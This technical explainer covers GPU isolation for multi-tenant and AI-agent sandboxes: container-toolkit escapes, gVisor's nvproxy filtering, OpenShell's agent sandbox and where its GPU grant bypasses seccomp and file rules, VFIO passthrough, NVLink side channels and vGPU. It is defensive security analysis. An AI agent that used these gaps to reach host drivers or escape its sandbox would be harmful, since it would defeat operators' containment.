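All three of the escapes from 2024 and 2025 succeeded before the tenant's program had sent any ioctl to the GPU driver. Strict device rules and a bug-free driver would not have prevented them, because the vulnerability was in the privileged code that gives the container access to the GPU. That code is more exposed on a platform that accepts customers' images, where any customer can try an attack, than at a company that runs only images it has built, where an attacker must first tamper with one.

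Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, especially where tenants share hardware. Wiz sells cloud-security products and so has an interest in alarming findings, but other companies give similar advice. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* also warned in May 2026, when describing an unrelated flaw in the Linux kernel, that containers are not a robust boundary.

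Red Hat gave CVE-2025-23266 the same score as NVIDIA, 9.0, but rated the flaw Important instead of Critical because an attacker cannot exploit it remotely and needs local access with low privileges in a container environment. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment the day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence about later attacks.

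Red Hat's reasoning is sound for a company that controls its own images, since an outsider has to get past other defences first. It doesn't apply to a shared GPU service, where each paying customer already has low-privilege local access in a container. The rating is compatible with Wiz's advice because Red Hat was judging how hard it is to get into a position to attack, and it still scored the damage from a successful attack as severe. The record of repeated escapes supports following Wiz's advice on platforms that run untrusted images.

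In the same bulletin, Google recommends GKE Sandbox as a second barrier, but GKE Sandbox is based on gVisor, which did not stop CVE-2024-0132. A virtual machine can contain this kind of escape if the toolkit runs inside it, because the hook then has root privileges only in the guest. The virtual machine also has to belong to a single tenant, because an attacker who escapes from one container can still reach other customers' containers in the same virtual machine.

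## Filtering calls to the host driver

Once a container has a GPU, its program can send the host's driver any command the driver accepts. Most programs need only some of these commands, so a sandbox can leave the driver in the host's kernel and block the other commands. gVisor does this for NVIDIA GPUs with a component called nvproxy, which an operator turns on with a flag. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, restricts a program's files, network connections and system calls but does not filter the commands it sends to the driver.

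### One ioctl through nvproxy

Suppose that a CUDA program needs the driver to create one of the numbered objects through which programs use the GPU. In gVisor's design, the request takes this route:

1. The program opens `/dev/nvidiactl`. The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, opens the real device file on the host. It keeps a separate host descriptor for each time the program opens the file.
2. The program sends the ioctl `NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC`. Its parameters include the class of object to create and the address of further settings. The call goes to the Sentry instead of the host's kernel.
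3. The Sentry looks up the command and the class among those it supports. If either is missing, it refuses the request, and gVisor's debug log records the gap.
4. The Sentry copies the parameters into its own memory, along with every structure they point to.
5. It replaces the program's addresses with the addresses of these copies, and replaces any file descriptors with the matching host descriptors.
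6. It sends the ioctl to the host's driver, which carries it out.
7. It copies the results back into the program's memory.

The separate host descriptors let the driver keep each opening of `/dev/nvidiactl` separate. The Sentry has to translate addresses and descriptors because the driver interprets them in the context of the calling process, which is now the Sentry. For example, when a program maps GPU memory, it puts the number of a newly opened descriptor in the ioctl's parameters. If that file is descriptor 9 in the program but 31 in the Sentry, forwarding 9 unchanged would direct the driver to the wrong file.

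### Which requests nvproxy refuses

According to gVisor's *package nvproxy*, nvproxy has four lists of what it supports for each driver version: ioctls for the main driver, ioctls for the unified-memory driver, object classes, and the control commands sent through a single ioctl. In 2023, a minimal CUDA program used 14 ioctls of the main driver. The project compiled its set of ioctls by running many GPU workloads, so the lists reflect what common programs need. A command's presence on a list is not evidence that the driver code that handles it is safe.

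gVisor also considered rejecting some requests because of their parameter values. The project could not tell how many of the driver's known vulnerabilities this would block, because NVIDIA publishes too little about them. It also expected new restrictions to be difficult to add after launch, since they might break programs that already worked.

Operators can further limit access to the driver through driver capabilities, which group its functions by purpose. By default, gVisor allows only `compute`, for CUDA, and `utility`. An operator has to enable `graphics` or `video`, and each exposes more of the host's driver. A container may request every capability through an environment variable, but it receives only those the operator has allowed. nvproxy also provides only the three kinds of device file that CUDA needs, which excludes display-related files and the capability files for MIG partitions.

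A second filter restricts the Sentry in case an attacker takes control of it. This filter uses seccomp, a Linux feature that allows or blocks a process's system calls according to their numbers and arguments. gVisor builds the rules from the enabled capabilities, so the Sentry can send the host only the ioctls that nvproxy supports. However, seccomp can't read data that an argument points to, so it can check that an ioctl is `NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC` but not the class of object requested in its parameters.

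| Part of the request | Checked by the Sentry | Checked by seccomp |
|---|---|---|
| ioctl command number | yes | yes |
| class of object to create | yes | no |
| control command inside an ioctl | yes | no |
| contents of DMA buffers | no | no |
| work submitted through mapped memory | no | no |

An attacker who controls the Sentry could therefore create objects and send control commands that nvproxy would normally refuse. gVisor's guide says that seccomp blocks the calls needed to exploit an unsupported feature, which is true when the feature has its own ioctl number. If the feature is instead one of the many commands inside a permitted ioctl, only the Sentry's code blocks it.

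### Support for individual driver versions

nvproxy must know the exact layout of each structure it copies. NVIDIA doesn't keep these layouts stable between releases, because its installer supplies a matching user-space library and kernel driver. gVisor sits between the two, and one gVisor release may run on hosts with different drivers. If a new driver moved an address within a structure, an older Sentry could translate the wrong bytes.

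gVisor therefore accepts only driver versions on its list. The list follows the drivers available in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's service for running containers across a cluster, and gVisor drops a version when GKE does. An operator can force gVisor to use the layouts of a listed version on an unlisted driver, but the project doesn't support this and treats bug reports from such systems as invalid.

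This dependence can delay security fixes. gVisor's developers advise users to install NVIDIA's driver updates promptly, since nvproxy can't fix a flaw in a command it forwards. But an operator who wants a newly patched driver may first have to wait for a gVisor release that supports it.

gVisor also depends on NVIDIA's software to set up the container. The guide lists only the legacy mode of NVIDIA's container runtime as supported. CVE-2024-0132 arose in that mode, so an operator should check what a particular gVisor release supports before relying on CDI's protection.

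### Memory mapping and overhead

nvproxy sets up a program's memory mappings but doesn't monitor the data that passes through them. How it sets them up depends on how gVisor intercepts system calls, which it can do in several ways, called platforms.

On platforms that run the program in ordinary host processes, gVisor makes the final `mmap` call from the program's own process, and NVIDIA's driver sets the mapping's properties, including whether the CPU may cache the memory. The wrong caching choice can cause unpredictable failures. On the KVM platform, which uses the CPU's virtualisation features, the Sentry manages the page tables and must choose the caching mode itself. The original proposal postponed GPU support on KVM for this reason. KVM now works for most programs, but gVisor describes CUDA's unified-memory allocation there as flaky.

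Unified memory needs a direct mapping on every platform. When the GPU accesses data that is still in main memory, it raises a page fault and the driver moves the data to GPU memory. The Sentry can't intercept GPU page faults, so it can't substitute its own buffer and copy data when the GPU needs it. gVisor therefore maps `/dev/nvidia-uvm` directly into the program's address space, as would happen without a sandbox.

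When a program shares some of its main memory with the GPU, the Sentry must first map those pages into its own address space as one continuous range. It sends the ioctl with that range's address, then removes the mapping but keeps its references to the pages until the program frees the corresponding driver object.

gVisor calls the overhead on GPU work "negligible" but gives no measurement. The claim is plausible for long computations, because a program can launch GPU kernels without a system call for the Sentry to handle. Programs that frequently create driver objects or map memory send more ioctls, so the result for a large training run may not apply to them.

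Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* reports that a gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 milliseconds, while GKE's small virtual machines take about one to two seconds and each reserve a quarter of a CPU and 130 MiB of memory. These figures describe sandboxes without a GPU workload, so they don't show how much nvproxy slows CUDA down.

### What GKE Sandbox offers for GPUs

gVisor keeps its protection against flaws elsewhere in Linux when nvproxy is on. One example from its guide is CVE-2022-0185, a Linux vulnerability whose exploitation requires system calls for namespaces and capabilities. The Sentry handles those calls itself, so a program inside the sandbox never reaches the vulnerable host code. Flaws in the GPU driver are the exception, as Google Cloud tells its customers: "gVisor doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities, but retains protection against Linux kernel vulnerabilities."

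GKE supports a narrower range of GPU work than gVisor itself:

| | GKE Sandbox with gVisor |
|---|---|
| Workloads | CUDA only |
| Generally available | T4, L4, A100 and H100 |
| In preview | H200, B200, GB200 and RTX PRO 6000 |
| Not supported | V100 and P100, which use proprietary drivers |
| Driver versions | the latest and the default for each GKE version |
| Missing features | include RDMA and IMEX |

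RDMA lets a network card transfer data to or from another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU, and IMEX is NVIDIA's service for sharing GPU memory between machines. A training job that spans several machines may need one or both, so a sandbox designed for single-GPU jobs may not work for it. Google considers adding such features case by case.

GKE Sandbox can also run containers in small virtual machines with their own Linux kernels, but these don't support GPUs. A customer who wants a GPU in GKE Sandbox must therefore use gVisor, which leaves the driver in the host's kernel. Google advises these customers not to use time-sharing, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate one sandbox from another.

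### OpenShell's restrictions around a GPU

OpenShell is an open-source runtime for AI agents. Its container sandboxes run an agent as an unprivileged user. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes the restrictions on the agent. Landlock, a Linux security feature, limits which files the agent can read or write. A seccomp filter blocks selected system calls, and a proxy refuses network connections that the operator's policy doesn't list.

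An operator adds a GPU to an OpenShell sandbox with the `--gpu` option. OpenShell then uses CDI if it is available and Docker's own GPU option otherwise. In June 2026, `--gpu` still gave Docker and Podman sandboxes every GPU on the host unless the operator named a particular device. The OpenShell roadmap includes a change to make one GPU the default.

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) claims that `--gpu` does not "modify or relax any aspect of the declared policy" and that the agent can use the GPU normally. Its use of "passthrough" includes giving a GPU to a container.

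OpenShell's seccomp filter allows any system call that it doesn't specifically block, and NVIDIA's list of blocked calls doesn't include `ioctl`. Once an agent has opened the GPU's device files, it can send the host's driver any command, including those that nvproxy would refuse. Giving the agent a GPU may leave the written policy unchanged, but that policy has no rules for GPU commands, and the agent can now reach a large body of privileged driver code that it couldn't reach before.

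A sandbox can't block `ioctl` altogether, because CUDA programs need it. *Add seccomp-BPF syscall filter for job isolation* (2026) describes a filter for batch jobs that blocks every system call except about 150. The allowed calls have to include `ioctl` for communication with the GPU driver and `mmap` for GPU memory. A seccomp rule could allow only certain ioctl numbers, but it couldn't inspect the commands inside those calls. Filtering the commands requires a proxy that can parse the driver's structures and, like gVisor, has to be adapted to each driver version.

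### Two conflicts between CUDA and OpenShell's rules

The claim is also wrong about the declared policy. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists `/proc` as read-only. Linux uses this directory to expose information about processes and some of their settings. CUDA writes its thread names there as it starts, so the read-only rule stopped CUDA programs from starting properly.

OpenShell adopted the fix, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026), on 3 June, eight days before the date on NVIDIA's claim. Whenever an operator requests a GPU, OpenShell now changes any read-only rule for `/proc` to read-write and logs the change. An earlier version included a check for whether the operator wanted the stricter rule, but elezar decided that the software had too little information to determine this and left an explicit setting for later work.

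The practical risk is probably modest, because the agent still runs as an unprivileged user and Linux's ordinary permissions on `/proc` still apply. But granting GPU access relaxes a declared file rule, and an operator who reads only the policy file would not know that.

The other conflict involved `memfd_create`, a system call that creates a file in memory with no path on disk. In April, *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026) added it to OpenShell's blocked calls. An agent could otherwise use such a file to run a program without going through Landlock's path-based rules. johntmyers described the call as having no legitimate use in the sandbox.

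A user then reported that CUDA would not start in OpenShell 0.0.53 or 0.0.54. `nvidia-smi` and the Vulkan graphics interface worked, but every CUDA program stopped with error 304, which indicates a failed operating-system call. The same workload ran in the same container when the user started it outside OpenShell's process restrictions. In a direct test, `memfd_create` failed with a permission error inside those restrictions and succeeded outside them. Turning off Landlock made no difference.

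These tests make the seccomp rule a likely cause, but they don't isolate it. Starting the program outside the sandbox removed all of OpenShell's process restrictions, and the user hadn't tried lifting only the block on `memfd_create`. elezar also expected the `/proc` change to get OpenShell's GPU tests working even with `memfd_create` still blocked, so the rule may not stop every CUDA program.

The user suggested three remedies, in order of preference: allowing only in-memory files that can't be executed, lifting the block when an operator requests a GPU, or adding a setting to change the block. The first is the best because it would still prevent the attack that led to the block. Seccomp can enforce it because the program passes the relevant flag directly as an argument. By late June 2026, none of the three appeared in NVIDIA's guide, which still listed `memfd_create` as blocked in every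 sandbox.

NVIDIA claims that OpenShell keeps its controls and lets users use the GPU normally. In this case it kept the control, but the user couldn't use the GPU normally. With `/proc`, the developers did the opposite and loosened the rule so that CUDA could start. A third control, available in Kubernetes, the system that GKE is based on, maps a container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host, which limits the damage from an escape. NVIDIA has not verified that this works with its GPU plugin and recommends it only for clusters without GPUs until operators have tested their GPU workloads.

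NVIDIA's claim is more accurate for the rest of the sandbox. A GPU grant doesn't open new network destinations or give the agent root privileges. These limits matter for an agent that might leak data, though they don't protect the driver. They depend on OpenShell's own code, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA OpenShell Linux Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) records an escape in that code, CVE-2026-65093. To keep an agent's ioctls away from the host's GPU driver, an operator can use OpenShell's virtual-machine option, which assigns the GPU to a guest.

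## Passing a whole GPU to a virtual machine with VFIO

OpenShell's virtual-machine option relies on passthrough, which on Linux uses a framework called VFIO. VFIO lets an ordinary program drive a physical device while the IOMMU limits what the device can access. Here, that program is the virtual machine monitor, which passes most of its access on to the guest. According to the Linux kernel documentation, UIO, an earlier Linux framework for drivers that run as ordinary programs, did not use the IOMMU and required root privileges to read a device's PCI settings.

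### From the host's driver to the guest's

A GPU connects to the rest of the machine through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for expansion cards. To move it into a virtual machine, the operator and the monitor go through these steps:

1. The operator stops the programs that use the GPU and unbinds the GPU from NVIDIA's driver on the host.
2. The operator binds it to `vfio-pci`, a general driver that can't run GPU work but gives another program controlled access to the device.
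3. The monitor opens the GPU through VFIO.
4. The monitor sets aside memory for the guest and has VFIO map that memory in the IOMMU, so that the GPU can reach it.
5. The monitor asks VFIO which register regions and interrupts the GPU has. It makes the registers appear in the guest's address space and arranges for the GPU's interrupts to reach the guest.
6. The guest starts, finds the GPU on its virtual PCI bus and loads its own NVIDIA driver.

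A CUDA program in the guest then opens `/dev/nvidiactl` and sends ioctls as usual, but they go to the guest's kernel. When the program rings the doorbell, the write normally bypasses the monitor and goes directly to the GPU. But a monitor can prevent direct access to some registers. For example, version 52.0 of Cloud Hypervisor, an open-source monitor, has an option to choose which register regions the guest can access directly, and it intercepts accesses to the others.

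The monitor doesn't need root privileges for any of this. Once the GPU is bound to `vfio-pci`, the operator can make an ordinary user the owner of its VFIO device file and run the monitor under that account.

Linux has two interfaces for the third step:

| | Group interface | iommufd |
|---|---|---|
| File for the device | one per group, such as `/dev/vfio/26` | one per device, such as `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0` |
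| File for the memory mappings | `/dev/vfio/vfio` | `/dev/iommu` |
| When access begins | after the monitor adds the group to a VFIO "container" and selects an IOMMU type | after the monitor binds the device to iommufd |
| Status | older; Linux developers plan to deprecate it | newer; recommended in the long term |

A VFIO container, which is unrelated to the containers in earlier sections, is a set of groups that share memory mappings. With iommufd, the monitor can open the device file but can't access the device until it claims control of the device's DMA. The kernel refuses the claim if another owner already controls a device in the same group. iommufd also supports newer IOMMU features, such as letting a guest manage its own mappings within limits the host sets. Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 added support for iommufd and kept the older interface.

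### A permitted and a blocked DMA request

The kernel documentation includes a short program that maps 1 MiB of memory for a device, starting at device address 0. Suppose this is all of a very small guest's memory, and the host keeps it in one block starting at physical address `0x7A300000`. One MiB is `0x100000` bytes, so the GPU may use device addresses from `0x0` to `0xFFFFF`. The IOMMU adds `0x7A300000` to each one to get the physical address.

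| GPU's request | What the IOMMU does |
|---|---|
| read at `0x2F000` | permits it and reads host address `0x7A32F000` |
| write at `0x180000` | blocks it, because the mapping ends at `0xFFFFF` |
| read at `0x7A32F000` | blocks it, because no mapping exists for this device address |

The last request fails, even though its address is a real host address where the guest's own data is stored, because the IOMMU treats every address from the GPU as a device address. A tenant who learns the host address of a secret therefore can't read it by giving that address to the GPU. In practice, the guest's memory is split into pages scattered across the host's memory, so the IOMMU looks up each page in a table instead of adding the same number to every address.

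Monitors usually map all of the guest's memory at its guest-physical addresses, so the guest's driver can work as it would on a real machine. But the GPU can then reach everything in the guest's memory, including the kernel, so these mappings protect the host and other guests but don't protect the guest from its own programs.

Mapping everything also forces the host to pin the guest's memory in RAM, because the GPU may access any page at any moment. A guest with 64 GiB therefore occupies 64 GiB even when idle. NanoVMs' *memory ballooning unikernels qemu firecracker oh my* points out that pinning rules out oversubscription, which means assigning guests more memory in total than the machine has.

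VFIO also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, which the `enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode` setting turns on. In this mode, the GPU could read and write any of the host's memory, which makes it unsafe on a machine that runs untrusted code.

### IOMMU groups and Access Control Services

The IOMMU can check only the requests that reach it. A PCIe switch may forward a request directly from one device to another, which is called a peer-to-peer transfer. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* gives the example of a guest's network card that sends a DMA write to an address in the guest's memory, where the same number is also the physical address of the host's disk controller. To shorten the route, the switch may deliver the write to the disk controller before the IOMMU has translated the address. This can happen by accident, or a hostile guest could choose the address on purpose.

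Linux sorts devices into IOMMU groups, the smallest sets of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from the rest of the machine. Devices share a group if they can reach each other without going through the IOMMU, or if the IOMMU can't tell their requests apart. It can't do so behind some older bridges, which put their own ID on every request that passes through them.

VFIO gives each group a single owner. In the kernel documentation's example, the operator wants to assign one device from group 26, which also contains a second device and a bridge. VFIO won't open the group until the host's drivers release both devices, but the bridge can stay as it is. In an example from ArchWiki, the Arch Linux community's documentation, a GPU shares a group with its own audio controller, so the two go to the guest together.

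The operator can leave the second device unused instead of passing it to the guest, but can't leave it bound to a host driver or give it to another tenant. Losing the use of an audio controller matters little, but a group that contains two GPUs can serve only one tenant.

PCIe Access Control Services (ACS) make smaller groups possible. ACS lets the operating system detect whether a switch or port can redirect requests between devices, and turn the redirection off so that the requests go up to the IOMMU. If any component between a device and the IOMMU doesn't support ACS, Linux treats the devices below that component as able to reach each other and puts them in the same group. Moving a card to a different slot sometimes solves the problem, because slots on the same board can connect through different components.

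Some users instead apply a kernel patch that overrides the ACS check. Linux then treats components as if they isolated their devices and makes the IOMMU groups smaller, but the hardware still routes requests the same way. The patch can be harmless, because some hardware isolates devices without reporting ACS, but the user doesn't know whether theirs does. Misdirected writes may be so rare that nobody connects the resulting crashes with the patch. Someone who assigns a spare GPU to their own guest mostly risks their own data. An operator with untrusted tenants could no longer be sure that the IOMMU checks every request from a tenant's GPU, which is the main protection in passthrough.

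Phoronix's *Cloud Hypervisor 38 Brings Extended CPU Affinity, Improved VFIO Device Support* reports that Cloud Hypervisor began to allow peer-to-peer transfers between all VFIO devices in the same virtual machine, partly to help workloads that use several GPUs.

### What passthrough removes and what remains

The tenant's ioctls no longer reach a driver in the host's kernel, so the host doesn't need to filter them and the operator doesn't have to maintain a list of supported driver structures. For a sandbox that gives each tenant one virtual machine, this is a large improvement over plain containers and gVisor.

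The host still runs a hypervisor, a monitor and VFIO, and any of them may have flaws. Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 fixed a memory-safety bug in its virtual disk, CVE-2026-45782, and several faults that let a guest crash the monitor. Most of these faults were in virtual devices such as disks and memory controls, and a guest with a GPU needs most of the same devices as one without.

The tenant also controls much more of the GPU. A program that uses the host's driver can reach the GPU only through objects the driver creates for it, whereas a guest with passthrough can write to the GPU's registers and send requests to its firmware directly. If the tenant exploits a flaw in that firmware, the IOMMU still limits which memory the GPU can reach. But the host can't assume the GPU is in a clean state, so it has to reset the GPU and clear its memory before another tenant uses it. Researchers have found attacks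 on GPU memory that work even with the IOMMU turned on.

The operator also gives up some control. The host has no NVIDIA driver attached to the GPU, so the operator can't run `nvidia-smi` there to see what the tenant is doing, and can't choose the tenant's driver version. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* says an operator can't move a running workload to another machine while it uses a passthrough GPU.

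Finally, only one virtual machine can use a passed-through GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, the driver in that virtual machine has exclusive access, so a tenant who needs a tenth of an H100 still occupies all of it. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) describes an experimental project by Nestri that lets several guests share a GPU without PCI passthrough. The project appeared in September 2026, so it's too new to count as an established security boundary.

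### GPU support in current sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, which runs AI agents in virtual machines, has experimental support for passthrough. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* lists the requirements:

| Requirement | Detail |
|---|---|
| Host | Linux on an x86-64 processor |
| GPU | an NVIDIA GPU that nothing else is using |
| Firmware setting | IOMMU on |
| Host kernel modules | `iommufd` and `vfio_pci` |
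| Guest driver | NVIDIA kernel modules built for the sandbox's own kernel, plus the matching libraries and firmware |

The GPU must be unused, which excludes many laptops and desktops whose only GPU runs the display. A user with a suitable machine turns on two settings and adds `--gpu` when creating the sandbox. Adding the flag to an existing sandbox has no effect.

Docker doesn't include NVIDIA's driver. It publishes kernel modules with each release, and the user runs a script that downloads the rest of the driver and packages everything for the guest. The user has to repeat this after an upgrade because the new release may have a different guest kernel. As with gVisor, users may have to wait for support for a newly patched driver, but in the meantime the old driver's flaws threaten only the guest.

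According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, OpenShell normally runs its virtual machines on libkrun, a small monitor, but on Linux it uses QEMU for those with a GPU. QEMU is an older and much larger program that supports a wide range of devices. OpenShell never selects virtual machines automatically, so an operator who doesn't ask for them gets containers, with the weaker protection described in the previous section.

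Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers started together) in its own virtual machine. Users keep their container images and usual tools, and Kata can attach a GPU through VFIO. Kata works with several virtual machine monitors, so an operator who needs GPUs must choose one that supports passthrough, such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor.

Small monitors have often lacked GPU support because their developers left out PCI. Firecracker emulates only five devices, starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead to each one. NanoVMs says Firecracker omitted PCI to start faster, which also ruled out GPUs. This suited the short functions that Amazon runs on it. Thousands of small guests can share a server if each uses little memory and most are idle, but a guest with a GPU pins its memory and occupies an expensive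 device. A machine with eight GPUs can serve at most eight such guests, so saving a few megabytes on each makes little difference.

Since then, Firecracker 1.13.0 has added optional PCI support for virtio devices, which are virtual devices designed for guests. Version 1.16.0 added a preview of attaching virtio disks, persistent memory and network cards to a running guest. Neither feature passes through a physical GPU, though PCI is a necessary step towards it.

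Debian's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a flaw in Firecracker's new PCI code that let a guest's root user write outside the intended memory. The guest could crash the monitor and, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might have been able to run code on the host. The flaw dates from 1.13.0, the release that introduced PCI, and was fixed in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. The flaw supports the developers' original caution, because a monitor without PCI could not have had it.

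### Dividing a server with NVSwitch

Large AI jobs use several GPUs that exchange data constantly, and PCIe is too slow for much of this traffic. NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs directly. NVIDIA later added NVSwitch, a chip that joins many NVLinks so that every GPU in a server can communicate with every other at full speed. These transfers don't pass through the IOMMU, so if an operator gives four GPUs to one tenant and four to another, something else has to block traffic between the two groups.

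On servers with NVSwitch, a program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions. The GPUs in a partition communicate at full NVLink speed and can't exchange traffic with those outside it. Fabric Manager determines the valid groupings while the server is running, whereas on cards joined by physical NVLink bridges, the wiring determines which GPUs belong together (Denneman, 2026, *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement*). Ubicloud, a cloud provider that uses Fabric Manager partitions, offers tenants one, two, four or eight GPUs.

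NVIDIA calls this arrangement the shared NVSwitch model. OpenNebula, a cloud-management platform, implements it by passing the switches through to a small service virtual machine that runs Fabric Manager. The tenants' virtual machines receive only GPUs and can't see the switches. This separation matters because a tenant who controlled a switch could change the partitions.

The alternative is full passthrough, which gives a tenant's virtual machine the switches along with the GPUs. Ubicloud rejected this option because it allowed virtual machines with only one GPU or all eight. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide also covers full-passthrough virtual machines with two, four and 16 GPUs, so the limit probably depends on the server model.

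For some partition layouts, such as two virtual machines with four GPUs each, NVIDIA tells operators to write their own software to control Fabric Manager. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes a driver that can control it in Kubernetes clusters and has separate options to turn on partitions and VFIO passthrough.

According to NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management*, partitions should assign each NVLink to one tenant, keep data paths separate, and place a GPU in only one partition at a time. Changing the partitions disrupts running workloads, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause those workloads first. These are NVIDIA's statements about its own design, not results from testing it with attacks.

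### Leakage over NVLink

Tenants who cannot read each other's data can still learn something from each other's traffic. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on a local server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Both machines connect their GPUs by direct NVLinks, without NVSwitch.

A shared link can leak information about a program's traffic in two ways. A transfer takes longer when another program is using the link, so a malicious program can time its own transfers to detect someone else's. NVIDIA's GPUs also have performance counters to help developers improve their programs, and some of these add up the traffic of every program on a link, not just that of the program reading them.

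In most of the experiments, the spy and the victim used the same operating system. The researchers first built covert channels, in which one program deliberately signals to another. They then trained classifiers to recognise what a victim was running. The F1 scores below combine the share of a classifier's answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 100%.

| Experiment | Machine | Timing only | With counters |
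|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise one of 18 applications, 2 GPUs | P100 | 82.69% | 92.22% |
| Recognise one of 18 applications, 2 GPUs | V100 | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| Recognise one of 18 applications, 8 GPUs | V100 | 73.41% | 85.40% |
| Recognise one of 50 characters drawn in Blender, 2 GPUs | V100 | 86.86% | 91.56% |

The covert channel based on timing carried 70.59 kilobits per second on the V100s, with an error rate of 4.78%. The one based on counters carried only 1.88 kilobits per second, because reading the counters is slow.

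The most relevant experiment for passthrough used two virtual machines with two V100s each. The victim drew characters in Blender on GPUs 0 and 1. The spy, in the other virtual machine, read a counter on GPU 2, which had an NVLink to GPU 1 that neither virtual machine was using. The counter still changed in step with the victim's traffic, and the best classifier identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57%, while random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

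Passthrough makes this attack easier in one respect, because a tenant chooses the driver in its own virtual machine. NVIDIA released a driver update that can restrict the counters to administrators, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a spy can install an older version, whatever driver the victim uses.

The experiment doesn't show that one Google customer can spy on another. The researchers rented one machine with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it, so they didn't test whether Google would give linked GPUs to different customers. They also assumed that the spy was already on the victim's machine. The spy recognised one of 50 known characters, all drawn against the same background, which is far from reading a victim's data or model weights.

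Restricting the counters is only a partial defence. When the researchers limited the spy to one reading per second, the F1 score for the characters stayed above 40%. With no counters, estimates from timing still gave more than 83%. That figure probably applies only to a spy in the same virtual machine as the victim. A spy in another virtual machine can't compete for the victim's links, so the paper's threat model rules out timing attacks between virtual machines. An operator who could block the counters from outside the guest might therefore stop the attack between virtual machines.

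Zhang and colleagues left NVSwitch for future work. If NVIDIA's description of its partitions is correct, no NVLink connects two tenants, so an attacker using the paper's method would have no link to monitor. But the tenants' traffic may still pass through the same switch chips, and the experiments don't show whether those chips leak information. On older servers with direct links, an operator can avoid the problem by assigning each group of linked GPUs to a single tenant.

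## Sharing a GPU among virtual machines with vGPU

NVIDIA's vGPU software presents one physical GPU as several virtual ones, so a tenant who needs only part of a GPU can share it with other virtual machines. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, by Jin, Guo and Zhang, lists Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr among the providers that rent out vGPUs. Azure's series based on the NVIDIA A10 launched in five regions in 2022 and was available in 48 by 2025. Virtual desktops and cloud gaming are common uses, but many vGPU types also run CUDA programs.

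### What the manager does

The Virtual GPU Manager, a program on the host, creates the vGPUs and gives each one a fixed block of GPU memory. NVIDIA says each vGPU has exclusive use of its block until the vGPU is destroyed. An A10 has 24 GB, enough for three vGPUs with 8 GB each or four with 6 GB. The vGPU appears as an ordinary GPU inside the virtual machine, which runs NVIDIA's driver in its own kernel.

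The manager divides the memory, but not the compute units. Each virtual machine uses all of them for a few milliseconds and then gives way to the next, an arrangement known as time-slicing. (An operator can instead base a vGPU on a MIG partition, which has compute units of its own.)

The manager handles operations that don't have to be fast, and the guest deals with the hardware directly for the rest:

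| Operation | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| creating a vGPU and assigning its memory | the manager |
| management requests from the guest's driver | the manager |
| submitting GPU kernels and copies | the GPU, without the manager |
| reading and writing main memory by DMA | the GPU, subject to the IOMMU |

The guest's driver puts work into channels, as on a physical machine. According to NVIDIA, a scheduler in the GPU's hardware then moves the work onto the compute and copy engines. This keeps overhead low, but it also means the manager doesn't inspect the work. A hostile guest can send its own requests to the manager, just as a hostile program can send its own ioctls to a driver. Because the vGPU software isn't open source, outsiders can't easily check how the manager handles such requests.

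### Mediated devices and SR-IOV

Linux needed a way to present these virtual GPUs to a virtual machine monitor. At first, each developer of such a device had to write a separate management interface and fit it into the monitor's software. Jia and Wankhede (2016), in *VFIO Mediated devices*, describe the common framework that replaced these interfaces. A mediated device is a virtual device that a driver on the host creates from a physical one. Its life has five steps:

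1. The vendor's driver registers the physical GPU with the framework and lists the types of virtual device it can create. Linux shows each type as a directory, with the number of devices of that type that are still available.
2. The operator writes a new identifier to the type's `create` file.
3. The vendor's driver sets up the device, and the monitor opens it through VFIO, much as it would open a physical GPU.
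4. When the GPU needs some of the guest's main memory, the driver asks VFIO to find the host's physical pages and pin them.
5. The operator writes `1` to the device's `remove` file to destroy it. The driver can refuse if the device is in use and it doesn't support removal at that point.

The fourth step requires a lot of trust in the vendor's driver. The IOMMU can't distinguish between DMA requests from guests that share one PCI device, so the driver must ensure that each guest's work uses only that guest's pages.

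Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), an extension of PCIe, moves this separation into hardware. An SR-IOV device has a physical function, which the host keeps, and several virtual functions, which the host can assign to guests. Each virtual function has its own ID on the bus, so the IOMMU can use a different set of mappings for each guest. NVIDIA says virtual functions provide "full IOMMU protection" for virtual machines that use vGPUs.

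The move to SR-IOV has been gradual. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* explains that the operator creates a mediated device on the physical function of older GPUs, but on a virtual function of GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards. For modern NVIDIA hardware, Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines* describes assigning the virtual function itself, without a mediated device. OpenStack's *Enable VFIO devices with kernel variant drivers* shows that this cloud-management platform can also give a guest an NVIDIA virtual function as an ordinary PCI device.

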